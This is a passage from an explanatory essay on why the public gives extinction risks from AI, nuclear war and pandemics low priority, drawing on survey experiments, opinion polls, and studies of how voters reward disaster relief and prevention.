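Slovic (2023) goes further in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, saying that people who would go to great lengths for one victim often become "numbly indifferent" to victims who are "one of many". Indifference would explain more of the public's weak reaction than levelling off does. But Slovic is describing how people react to genocide, where the victims are others. The experiments with birds and refugees also asked about harm to others, whereas extinction would kill the person answering the question, along with their children and friends. Someone with no feeling for strangers would still have a selfish reason to prevent it, at least if it might come within their lifetime.

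Scope neglect can matter more when the probability is low, because then only the size of the outcome can make the risk important. Suppose people multiply the probability of a disaster by its perceived size, with b at 0.32, as in the war study. A 5% chance of losing all 8 billion people, which is the public's median estimate for this century, would then weigh as much as the certain loss of about 690,000 people in a single disaster. That is far below the expected toll of 400 million, but a disaster certain to kill 690,000 people would still alarm any government. At a probability of 1%, the equivalent falls to about 4,500 deaths, roughly the toll of a bad earthquake. These figures are only illustrations, because the exponent came from judgments about past wars and nobody has shown that it holds for billions of deaths. They suggest that numbing explains little of the weak reaction among people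 who believe in a 5% risk, and a lot of it among people who think the risk is much smaller.

### Parfit's comparison

The discussion so far treats extinction as a very large number of deaths. It would also end the human species, and a person could think that this matters more than the deaths do. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Psychic Numbing* describes two reasonable ways to value lives. The first counts every life the same, so the value of protecting lives rises in proportion to their number. In the second, each further life matters more than the last once losses threaten the extinction of a people.

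The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a way to separate these views in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone will agree that peace is best and extinction worst. Parfit then asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the war that kills 99%, or the one between that war and the war that kills everyone. He expected most people to choose the first difference, but he thought the second was greater because humanity could recover from anything short of extinction and might have a very long future.

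Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left out the nuclear war, and lowered the death toll in the middle case from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100% deaths.

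In the main study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. The control version was the one just described. In another, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In the sterilization version, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children. In the "salience" version, people died as in the control, but the researchers also asked participants to remember the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from extinction. In the utopia version, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it went extinct, even if it first had to recover from the loss of 80% of its people.

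The researchers repeated the whole study with 855 Americans, and only the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students. They also recruited 71 people through an effective altruism newsletter and related online groups, and all 71 named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
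|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term consequences made salient | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In Britain, every change to the control version significantly raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. In the US, the effect of sterilization fell just short of significance (P = 0.059), so it is the least secure of the results. The figures also leave out people who gave a different ranking at the start (17% of the British control group and 34% of the Oxford one). If those people are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British shares fall to 19% in the control version, 39% with the reminder and 67% in the utopia version. The Oxford control figure falls to 24%, which removes most of the apparent difference between the students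 and the general public.

### Overlooking the future, or giving it less weight

Parfit was right about what most people would say. Schubert and colleagues think people give this answer partly because they feel strongly for the victims and so overlook the long-term future. But people could also have considered the future and decided that the death and suffering of those now alive matter more.

The control answer doesn't show which of these is true, and it isn't evidence of scope neglect. Someone who counts deaths accurately will judge the step from 0 to 80% to be four times as large as the step from 80% to 100%, and someone as numb to numbers as people in the war study would judge it to be more than thirteen times as large. To judge the last step larger, people have to value something besides the number of deaths.

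More people found extinction uniquely bad in the zebra and sterilization versions, which involved fewer or no human deaths. This confirms that the deaths influenced answers in the control version. It doesn't show whether they distracted people from the future or outweighed it, because the shift would occur either way. The zebra result may also be partly due to conservation campaigns, which have no human equivalent and have taught people to value animal species as well as individual animals.

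The salience version is a better test because it mostly reminded people of things they could have worked out for themselves. The share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled in both countries, which is good evidence that many people had overlooked the future. Participants who scored as more reflective on a short test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But half of the British group and 61% of the Americans read the reminder and still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. Some of those who changed their answer may also have learned something new from the reminder. The control version never mentions recovery, and someone who assumes civilisation would not survive losing 80% of its people has little reason to see extinction as much worse.

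Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the British results can be used to divide the public roughly into four. About a quarter found extinction uniquely bad without prompting, another quarter did so once reminded of the long-term future, and another quarter did so only when the future was certain to be wonderful. The last quarter did not do so even then. In the US the corresponding shares were about 19%, 21%, 27% and 33%. On these numbers, failing to consider the long-term future explains the answers of roughly a fifth to a quarter of the public, while a larger share still did not find extinction uniquely bad after a reminder. Even the first figure may be too high, because an instruction in bold type to consider the long term gives participants a strong hint about what the researchers have in mind.

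The people who needed the promise of a utopia may have had modest expectations of the future. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected better thought extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). Someone who expects centuries of more wars and more poverty can give the future limited weight without having forgotten it. The utopia result counts against the strictest alternative, that only people already alive matter, because most of those who would enjoy the utopia have yet to be born. But participants who read about the utopia also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been responding to that loss instead.

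Giving priority to existing people is a respectable position in philosophy. Coleman and colleagues note that under some ethical theories extinction is bad only to the extent that it causes suffering, while under others it is one of the worst possible outcomes because of the future it would prevent. Parfit's conclusion is easiest to reach for someone who thinks the world improves whenever a happy person comes into existence, and the 183 Americans were lukewarm about that idea, averaging 4.45 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Yet the public still places some value on the future. Coleman and colleagues' participants most strongly endorsed three reasons for calling extinction bad: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die.

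The people devoted to reducing existential risk gave Parfit's answer without prompting, and Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may motivate them. But they could also have come to this judgment after joining effective altruism, where Parfit's argument is well known. Also, only 28 of them answered the control question.

This difference of opinion does not explain public indifference. Even if the future counts for nothing, an event that kills everyone is worse than any other disaster, so people who count only deaths have ample reason to prevent it. The two views lead to different choices mainly over measures that would save very few people. For example, someone who agrees with Parfit would pay almost any price for a shelter that kept 10,000 people alive through a nuclear winter, while someone who counts only deaths would value it about as much as preventing a single large earthquake.

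## Why belief in the danger does not make it a priority

People who expect extinction, and agree that it would be terrible, still seldom count it among their main concerns. In Jain's poll of 3,008 US voters, which the American magazine *The Argument* ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction therefore put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters, perhaps because of jobs. Rounding could account for the difference, so expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made voters hardly more likely to treat it as a leading issue.

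Jain's headline describes these voters as people who "don't care", which goes too far. Each voter could choose only two issues, so someone who would have put AI third looks the same in the results as someone who never thinks about it.

Surveys about nuclear war showed a similar gap forty years earlier. In *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (1986), Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick found that many more people named nuclear war as the country's most important problem when they chose from a list than when they answered an open question.

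Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found the same combination of pessimism and low concern. In local surveys, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. Nationally, about 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving one as poor, and 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Yet most seldom worried about nuclear war, and very few wrote to a politician, gave money or signed a petition. Thirty years later, FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) found that nuclear weapons still ranked exceptionally low among the American public's concerns.

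### Questions about the country today

Since the 1930s, pollsters have mostly measured priorities by asking what people think is the most important problem facing the country today. This wording puts extinction risks at a disadvantage, because they threaten the whole world and lie mostly in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested how much the wording matters. In September 2009 they asked each of 906 American adults one of four randomly chosen versions of the question and counted the first problem each person named.

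| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment | Nuclear weapons | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nothing is done | 10% | 25% | 2% | 1% |

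A telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November confirmed the pattern. The researchers then tested twelve wordings on another 3,486 people to separate the effects of each change in wording. Asking about the world instead of the country raised the share naming global warming or the environment by about 10 points, and asking about the future instead of today raised it by about 6. The phrase about nothing being done added 2 points, and changing "important" to "serious" made no difference.

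The low ranking of climate change therefore came largely from the question. Nuclear weapons and disease gained almost nothing, although a swine flu pandemic was under way at the time. Even when people look ahead to the whole world's future, they seldom think of these two dangers first. That probably reflects what is on their minds and not just an awkward question, since *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found experimentally that open answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns.

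### Extinction alone and against other issues

In their five studies, Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general. For the two that were experiments, the table gives the answers of participants who received no intervention.

| Study | Participants | Date | Design | Median estimate of extinction risk this century | Median risk needed to make it the very highest priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
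| 1a | 185 Americans | July 2022 | Survey | 5% | 30% |
| 1b | 143 Chinese | February 2023 | Shorter version of the same survey | 15% | 40% |
| 2 | 251 Americans | March 2024 | Survey with a ranking of eight issues | 5% | – |
| 3 | 1,000 Americans | January 2023 | Experiment on comparing extinction with the loss of a city | – | 20% |
| 4 | 568 Americans | March 2023 | Experiment on teaching expected value | 12% | 22% |

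The researchers had guessed that Chinese participants would give lower estimates of the risk, but the two countries' estimates did not differ significantly. In both countries, most participants set a threshold above their own estimate (71% of the Americans in Study 1a and 64% of the Chinese).

People gave extinction risk high priority when asked about it alone, but ranked it low against other issues. In Study 1a, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%, roughly what it spends on health care. In Study 2, participants ranked extinction against seven other issues, and it came sixth on average. Health care came first, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transportation and car crashes ranked lower than extinction.

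Sixth place describes most participants poorly, though. The standard deviation of extinction's ranks, a measure of how widely they spread, was 2.7, by far the largest of the eight issues. Random ranking would have given about 2.3. Many participants must therefore have ranked extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

Schubert and colleagues got a more favourable answer when they asked for a direct comparison. Their 183 American participants rated funding work against extinction as more important than funding areas such as education and health care, averaging 5.43 on a scale where 4 meant equally important. But these participants were answering a series of questions about extinction, and they judged the other areas of government together, whereas participants in the Study 2 ranking had to weigh extinction against each issue separately.

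Coleman and colleagues next tried to change people's priorities by reasoning with them. In Study 3, described earlier, thinking about the loss of a city lowered people's threshold for extinction. All participants then said how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The averages were 0.64 with the city comparison and 0.54 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

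In Study 4, half the participants took a 10-to-15-minute course on expected value, which means multiplying the chance of an outcome by its size. One exercise was about a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. In this group, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right, and the researchers then told the group to apply the method to extinction. Their priority scores were almost identical to the untrained group's (−0.69 and −0.68), and their threshold barely differed. But their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% compared with 12%. As a result, 77% of the trained group gave an estimate below their own threshold, compared with 61% of the untrained group. The researchers had hoped the training would lower this share.

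Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. The course also left out how much the available measures would reduce the risk. Suppose a programme cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average, it would save 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, fewer than a health programme certain to save 10,000. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely, but doubts that money would change the odds much, can rank preventing it below health care without contradiction.

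### Competing worries

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI scientists and company heads. It called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In one American survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Pollsters then put the statement to a new sample, in which 31% disagreed, and asked people to explain their answers. These were the main reasons among those who disagreed:

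| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable enough to do such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Some people gave more than one reason. The most common objection, that other issues took priority, came from only about 11% of the whole sample. The statement named nuclear war and pandemics alongside AI, which made this objection easier to raise, and many people replied that those dangers were more serious. A person can believe that and still want governments to act on AI. Younger people raised other priorities more often than older people (43% against 28%), frequently mentioning climate change. People may also have decided first and found their reasons afterwards.

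One account of this competition is the "finite pool of worry", an idea associated with the psychologist Elke Weber. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat alarms them more, others alarm them less. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British residents before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues later found that people who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about climate change. But people did pay less attention to climate change, at least on Twitter, where discussion of it fell as discussion of the pandemic rose.

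So worry about health care probably doesn't reduce people's worry about extinction. Attention is more limited than worry, and places in a top-two ranking are more limited still. A ranking makes issues compete whether or not they compete in anyone's mind, so a voter can be very frightened of nuclear war and still name the cost of living and health care as the top two issues.

### Distance in time and from daily life

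Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the dangers of AI stay theoretical for voters who have not seen its effects in their own lives. Consistent with this, voters in their poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which the pollsters describe as the two most exposed to AI. But people can see automation take some jobs before it takes others, and there is no comparable early experience of extinction, so it is unclear what would make that danger feel real in time.

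Distance in time explains some of the reaction to AI, since about a fifth of those who rejected the 2023 statement said that AI was not a threat yet. It explains much less of the reaction to nuclear war. Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* reports that in October 2024, 32% of 1,000 US adults thought a nuclear war likely within three years. Anyone who literally believed that would have good reason to treat the matter as urgent. The public does not disregard the future either. In the telephone survey by Yeager and colleagues, 76% wanted the government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into serious problems the world will face if nobody stops them, though the question did not mention the cost.

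Distance from daily life better explains why people give nuclear war low priority, because a person can go for years without a reminder of it. Fiske found that people mostly described nuclear war in abstract terms, such as total destruction, and mentioned ruined buildings more than dead or injured people. Antinuclear activists had more detailed images and thought about the subject often, on the order of several minutes a day. Attention can rise quickly when the danger becomes visible. The share of Americans who named a foreign problem as the country's most important rose from 35% in August 1962 to 72% in November, just after the Cuban missile crisis. By September 1963 only 3% named Cuba, although both superpowers still had their nuclear weapons.

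### A low sense of control

Most people think humanity could reduce the risk of extinction. In Study 1a by Coleman and colleagues, 92% said humanity could reduce it at least slightly. In Study 4, 67% leaned towards agreeing that society could reduce it meaningfully this century. In Study 2, participants rated how much different groups could reduce it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a large extent). Governments averaged 5.78, companies 4.87, social movements 3.99 and typical citizens only 3.04.

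These answers explain inaction much better than they explain low priority. A person who feels powerless has little reason to join a campaign, but can still want the government to put extinction first, just as people want it to prevent recessions they could not prevent themselves. The answers also don't show how much people think governments would achieve. Coleman and colleagues point out that some participants may expect any reduction in the risk to be too small to justify heavy spending, or may consider extinction inevitable in the long run.

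Fiske's comparison of activists with other citizens supports the link between feeling in control and taking action. The two groups held fairly similar views about nuclear weapons, but activists thought about them more and believed that citizens working together could influence the government. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought nobody could prevent a nuclear war but that they could survive one, and they reported little worry. These are correlations, and activism may itself make people feel more effective.

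Fiske also defends the majority who do nothing about nuclear war. If one citizen's efforts make no difference to whether a war happens, staying calm and inactive is not irrational, however terrible the war would be. This defence is sound for an individual but not for everyone together, because a government may respond to a million people even if any one of them could have stayed at home without changing the result.

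### Human causes and divine causes

Believing in the danger can also discourage action, depending on what people think causes it. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about the end of the world in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. It measures five beliefs: how near the end is, how much humans will cause it, how much a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much personal influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

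The researchers then randomly assigned each American to read about one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions included spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem and imposing martial law, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026).

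UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw more risk and supported more extreme action. Support was also higher among people who felt they had personal influence, and lower among those who expected a divine cause. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism, neuroticism and conspiratorial thinking. The study was correlational, so it cannot show that changing someone's beliefs about the end of the world would change the policies they support.

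People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action against it, which puzzled the researchers. Billet suggested to the German broadcaster DW that global threats are easier to bear for people who believe they have a part to play and that a utopia will follow.

About a third of the Americans said the world would end within their lifetime, far more than the 6% in the 2018 survey who put the chance of human extinction within 50 years at half or more. Many in that third may have been thinking of a religious event that some people survive or that leads to a better world. The risks participants read about also ranged from nuclear war to supply chain collapse, so the results concern reactions to large threats in general.

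Belief in a divine cause can't explain the responses of voters in *The Argument*'s poll, because anyone who expects extinction from AI has a human-made cause in mind. The findings of Billet and colleagues suggest that these voters would favour action, and they may have done so. Each of Billet's participants judged a single risk, with nothing competing for the money. Extinction also did well on this kind of question in Study 1a.

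### Answers without a settled opinion

Survey respondents often answer questions they have never considered. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes", after finding that Americans interviewed several times between 1956 and 1960 changed their answers on some issues almost at random. If many answers about extinction are non-attitudes, there may be no gap between those respondents' beliefs and priorities to explain, because they had no firm belief.

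Some participants in Study 1a contradicted themselves. Of the 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. But 71% estimated the risk to be lower than the level they said would make reducing it the highest priority. These shares add up to 134%, so at least a third of the sample must have done both. Some probably agreed with the first statement just because it sounded right.

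The priority scores in the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. The groups that received no intervention came from the same recruitment website and compared extinction with the same five issues on the same scale. Yet the average was 0.54 in January 2023, favoring extinction prevention, and −0.68 in March, favoring the current issues. Question order may explain the difference. The January group had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it came about, while the March group had first estimated how likely extinction was. If so, people's priorities depend partly on whether they have just thought about the disaster's size or its probability.

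Some evidence suggests that people's answers reflect real beliefs. Most people in the 2018 survey, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, reported high confidence in their 50-year estimates, even though they could have chosen "I have no idea" at the bottom of the confidence scale. When Verasight asked whether a nuclear war was likely within three years, 19% said they didn't know, so the other four-fifths had at least a leaning. But opinions on AI were still forming when *The Argument* ran its poll. Its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, said nothing about them was "stable or stagnant".

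Non-attitudes should be easy to change, and the probabilities people gave did change easily. A short course more than halved the typical estimate, and thinking about a city halved the threshold, but neither changed the priority scores. People may have a lasting sense that health care and poverty matter but only a makeshift sense of how likely extinction is. If so, an argument that changes their estimate of the probability will not change the priority they give it. The swing between January and March is evidence against even that much stability, and nobody has tested this by asking the same people to rank extinction twice.

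## Why voters seldom reward prevention

Politicians have little reason to expect that preventing a disaster will win them votes, because prevention costs money now and its benefits come later in a form that voters can't see. If politicians did expect to gain votes this way, voters could get protection from a disaster without ranking it among their main concerns.

Suppose a government halves the yearly risk of some global catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The chance of avoiding it during a four-year term rises from 99.6% to 99.8%, so voters will almost certainly have the same experience whether or not the policy worked. But they will notice the tax that paid for it. In a 2005 review of *Catastrophe*, a book by the American judge Richard Posner, Wiener contrasts sudden catastrophes, which may give no warning, with the overuse of resources, where rising prices can warn people while there is still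 time to act.

Prevention is also a public good, meaning that it protects even people who did not pay for it, and nobody can exclude them. Schubert and colleagues cite the argument that this free riding leads to too little investment. A government can solve the problem within its own country by taxing everyone, but no authority can tax every country. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the United States paid to reduce the risk of extinction, about 96% of the people protected would live elsewhere. The spending might still be worthwhile for Americans alone, but each government would prefer that another one paid.

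Posner's rough figures suggest that prevention is worth the money, which gives voters a reason to reward it. He valued each life at only $50,000 and counted 12 billion lives, half of them belonging to future generations, which put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be worth $600 million. Wiener considered this an underestimate, since the US government was using about $7 million per life to assess health regulations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the value of the distant future. It is harder to show how much a particular programme would reduce the risk.

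### Nobody left to punish a failure

After an ordinary disaster, voters can remove the leaders they blame, but extinction would leave no voters or courts. Wiener calls this lack of later punishment "underdeterrence" and counts it among the reasons societies neglect rare catastrophes. Short terms of office add to the problem. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a law article about dangerous research, quotes Posner's *Catastrophe* on this point. Posner expected politicians to discount unlikely disasters steeply because the time they have left in office limits the possible harm to their careers.

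Liability law has the same gap. LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that nobody could collect damages after a large enough AI catastrophe, because the company responsible would be bankrupt or the legal system would have stopped working. It proposes that courts impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Voters could in principle punish leaders for such accidents too, but they would have to know how close the accident came to disaster.

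Even when leaders face too little punishment for neglecting extinction risks, they still have some motive to reduce them, since extinction would kill them and their families too. But a selfish leader who puts the risk at 0.1% a year would see only a 0.4% chance of dying this way during a four-year term, and may be far more likely to lose the next election over a tax rise.

The higher the risk of extinction, the less incentive people may have to invest in preventing it, according to an economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). In the model, people discount future benefits because nobody may be alive to enjoy them. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but this doesn't make up for the risk of extinction. For a family line of constant size, a benefit t years away keeps a share (1 − M)^t of its value,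 where M is the yearly risk of extinction. This share equals the chance that humanity survives until then, so a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value at a yearly risk of 0.1% but only 8% at a risk of 5%.

That conclusion depends on how the investment reduces risk. If each year of survival is worth 1 and the risk stays constant at M per year, the whole expected future is worth 1/M in the model. A measure that cuts this year's risk by a fixed amount is worth less when M is high, because the future it protects is worth less. But a measure that removes this year's risk entirely is worth M × 1/M, which equals 1 whatever the risk. So the paradox applies to only some kinds of prevention, and the model doesn't show that real people reason this way.

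### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Nobody can study how voters reward the prevention of extinction, so the best evidence comes from floods, storms and other natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared each county's vote for the president's party in the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and earthquake planning. Their statistical model allowed for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county.

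Relief spending won votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and an extra vote cost about $27,000 on average. Preparedness spending had no significant effect, and most estimates were slightly negative. Imprecise data can't fully explain the contrast, because the difference between the two effects was significant. But preparedness spending averaged only $195 million a year, compared with $3.05 billion for relief, so voters had little to notice. Healy and Malhotra checked larger preparedness projects and found no sign that voters rewarded them.

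They also estimated that when preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Including savings in later cycles, and assuming 4% annual interest and defences that lose 6% of their effectiveness each year, they put the total at about $15 per dollar.

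The $15 figure is rough. Given the standard error alone, savings in the first cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably save less if governments had already paid for the most urgent work.

Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not short-sighted in the usual sense, although the paper's title calls them myopic. Voters also gave no reward for preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved credit probably doesn't explain the lack of reward. The effect of spending depended on who received the money. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals,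 so the data can't show whether voters undervalue prevention or prefer money paid to them. Either way, the result is discouraging for efforts to reduce extinction risks, because those efforts mostly protect everyone rather than particular individuals.

Disaster relief doesn't always win votes either. The federal government paid out more than $94.8 billion after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, yet the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that news coverage of the mishandled early response outweighed the money. But voters were punishing the failure to help victims quickly more than the earlier neglect of the levees.

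### When voters know about prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) write in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that several later studies confirmed that relief wins votes but did not measure prevention spending. They also object to inferring from election results that voters are indifferent to prevention. Relief follows an event already in the news, while prevention often gets no coverage, so voters may value prevention without knowing that anyone provided it. Healy and Malhotra had raised this possibility but had no data on media coverage to test it.

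Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Of these, 69% would prioritise prevention over relief and 20% would do the reverse. Respondents then rated imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had increased spending on prevention or relief by raising taxes and cutting other programmes. Increasing prevention spending raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, while increasing relief spending raised it by 1.5 points.

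These answers conflict with the county results less than they seem to. Some voters in the counties had received relief payments, whereas the survey respondents were judging a general policy. The survey also told everyone what the governor had done. It is good evidence that voters would like a politician who invests in prevention, but real politicians benefit only if voters hear about the investment and still care about it on election day.

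Referendums avoid the information problem because they name prevention on the ballot. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which a legislature asked voters to approve a measure solely about preparing for natural disasters. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that state legislatures put to voters over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster. Still, the results show that voters will often agree to pay for prevention when asked directly.

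Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, provides weaker evidence that publicity helps. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for preparedness work that involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in the counties involved than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this.

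Telling people that prevention works also raises support for it. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. People who received no extra information gave preparedness an average of $44 million. Others first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and gave only about $5 million more.

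The uninformed group gave preparedness 44% of the money, while in Healy and Malhotra's data the federal government gave it about 6% of its combined spending on relief and preparedness. Public opinion therefore doesn't explain why preparedness spending was so low. Gilens and colleagues cite a survey in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention, so some politicians may be responding to a preference that voters don't have.

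In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, neither respondents' own reports of being affected by a disaster nor local records of damage and injuries predicted how they divided the money. The most patient respondents allocated about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient did. This fits the idea that impatience weakens support for prevention, but the effect is far too small to explain why governments spend so little on it.

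### Pandemics after COVID-19

COVID-19 tests the information explanation, because everyone knew about the disaster and many people could see that governments had been unprepared. Yet it hardly changed what Britons thought might end humanity. In 2016, 27% told YouGov that a pandemic was among the most likely causes of extinction, and 30% said so in early 2022, a difference within the margin of error. Almost half said the pandemic had not changed their confidence in humanity's survival, while 25% were less confident and 19% were more confident.

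COVID-19 showed that a new disease can spread everywhere, but it killed well under 1% of the world's population, so it provided little evidence that a disease could kill everyone. People may even have found it reassuring that scientists developed vaccines within a year.

The share of Britons who wanted the government to have contingency plans for a pandemic rose by 11 points between 2016 and 2022, to 84%, the highest figure for any threat on the list. COVID-19 may not explain the whole increase, because support for plans against robots or AI rose by 16 points over the same period, from 27% to 43%. Respondents also did not have to give anything up to support a plan for any threat on the list.

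The American surveys by Gilens and colleagues were a harder test of support for prevention because they mentioned that more spending might mean higher taxes. In 2021, even most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government thought the government had spent too little on pandemic preparation before COVID-19. When the researchers surveyed another 2,104 people in late 2023, support for spending more on disaster prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief. They supported prevention about equally for natural disasters and public health disasters.

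American pandemic spending has also favored relief over prevention. Congress approved more than $4 trillion for relief and the response to COVID-19. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a preparedness plan costing about $65 billion over seven to ten years, less than 2% of that sum, and Congress never funded it in full. In August 2025 the Trump administration began winding down nearly $500 million of federal projects on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus.

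International cooperation went further, though without the United States, which left the World Health Organization in January 2026. In May 2025 the organisation's member states adopted an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. They postponed one of the most disputed parts, the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, and countries could not ratify the agreement until they had agreed on those rules.

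In the United States, funding did not follow public opinion. Support for prevention slipped after 2021, but far too little to explain why a plan of that size failed during the pandemic. Party conflict over lockdowns and vaccines probably made preparedness harder to pass, yet majorities in the most sceptical groups still thought the government had spent too little beforehand. Politicians could ignore that view at little electoral risk, because people who support preparedness in a survey can still vote on other issues.

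## Close calls and their late disclosure

A close call, which psychologists call a near miss, is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. Close calls are among the few ways to learn about extinction risks from experience, but people often find them reassuring, and governments have kept some of the most serious ones secret for decades.

### "The system held" or "we were nearly lost"

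If a hurricane turns away from a city hours before it was due, one resident might conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes, and another that only luck saved it. In *Close encounters*, the risk researcher Robin Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" when people draw the reassuring conclusion and "vulnerable" when they draw the alarming one.

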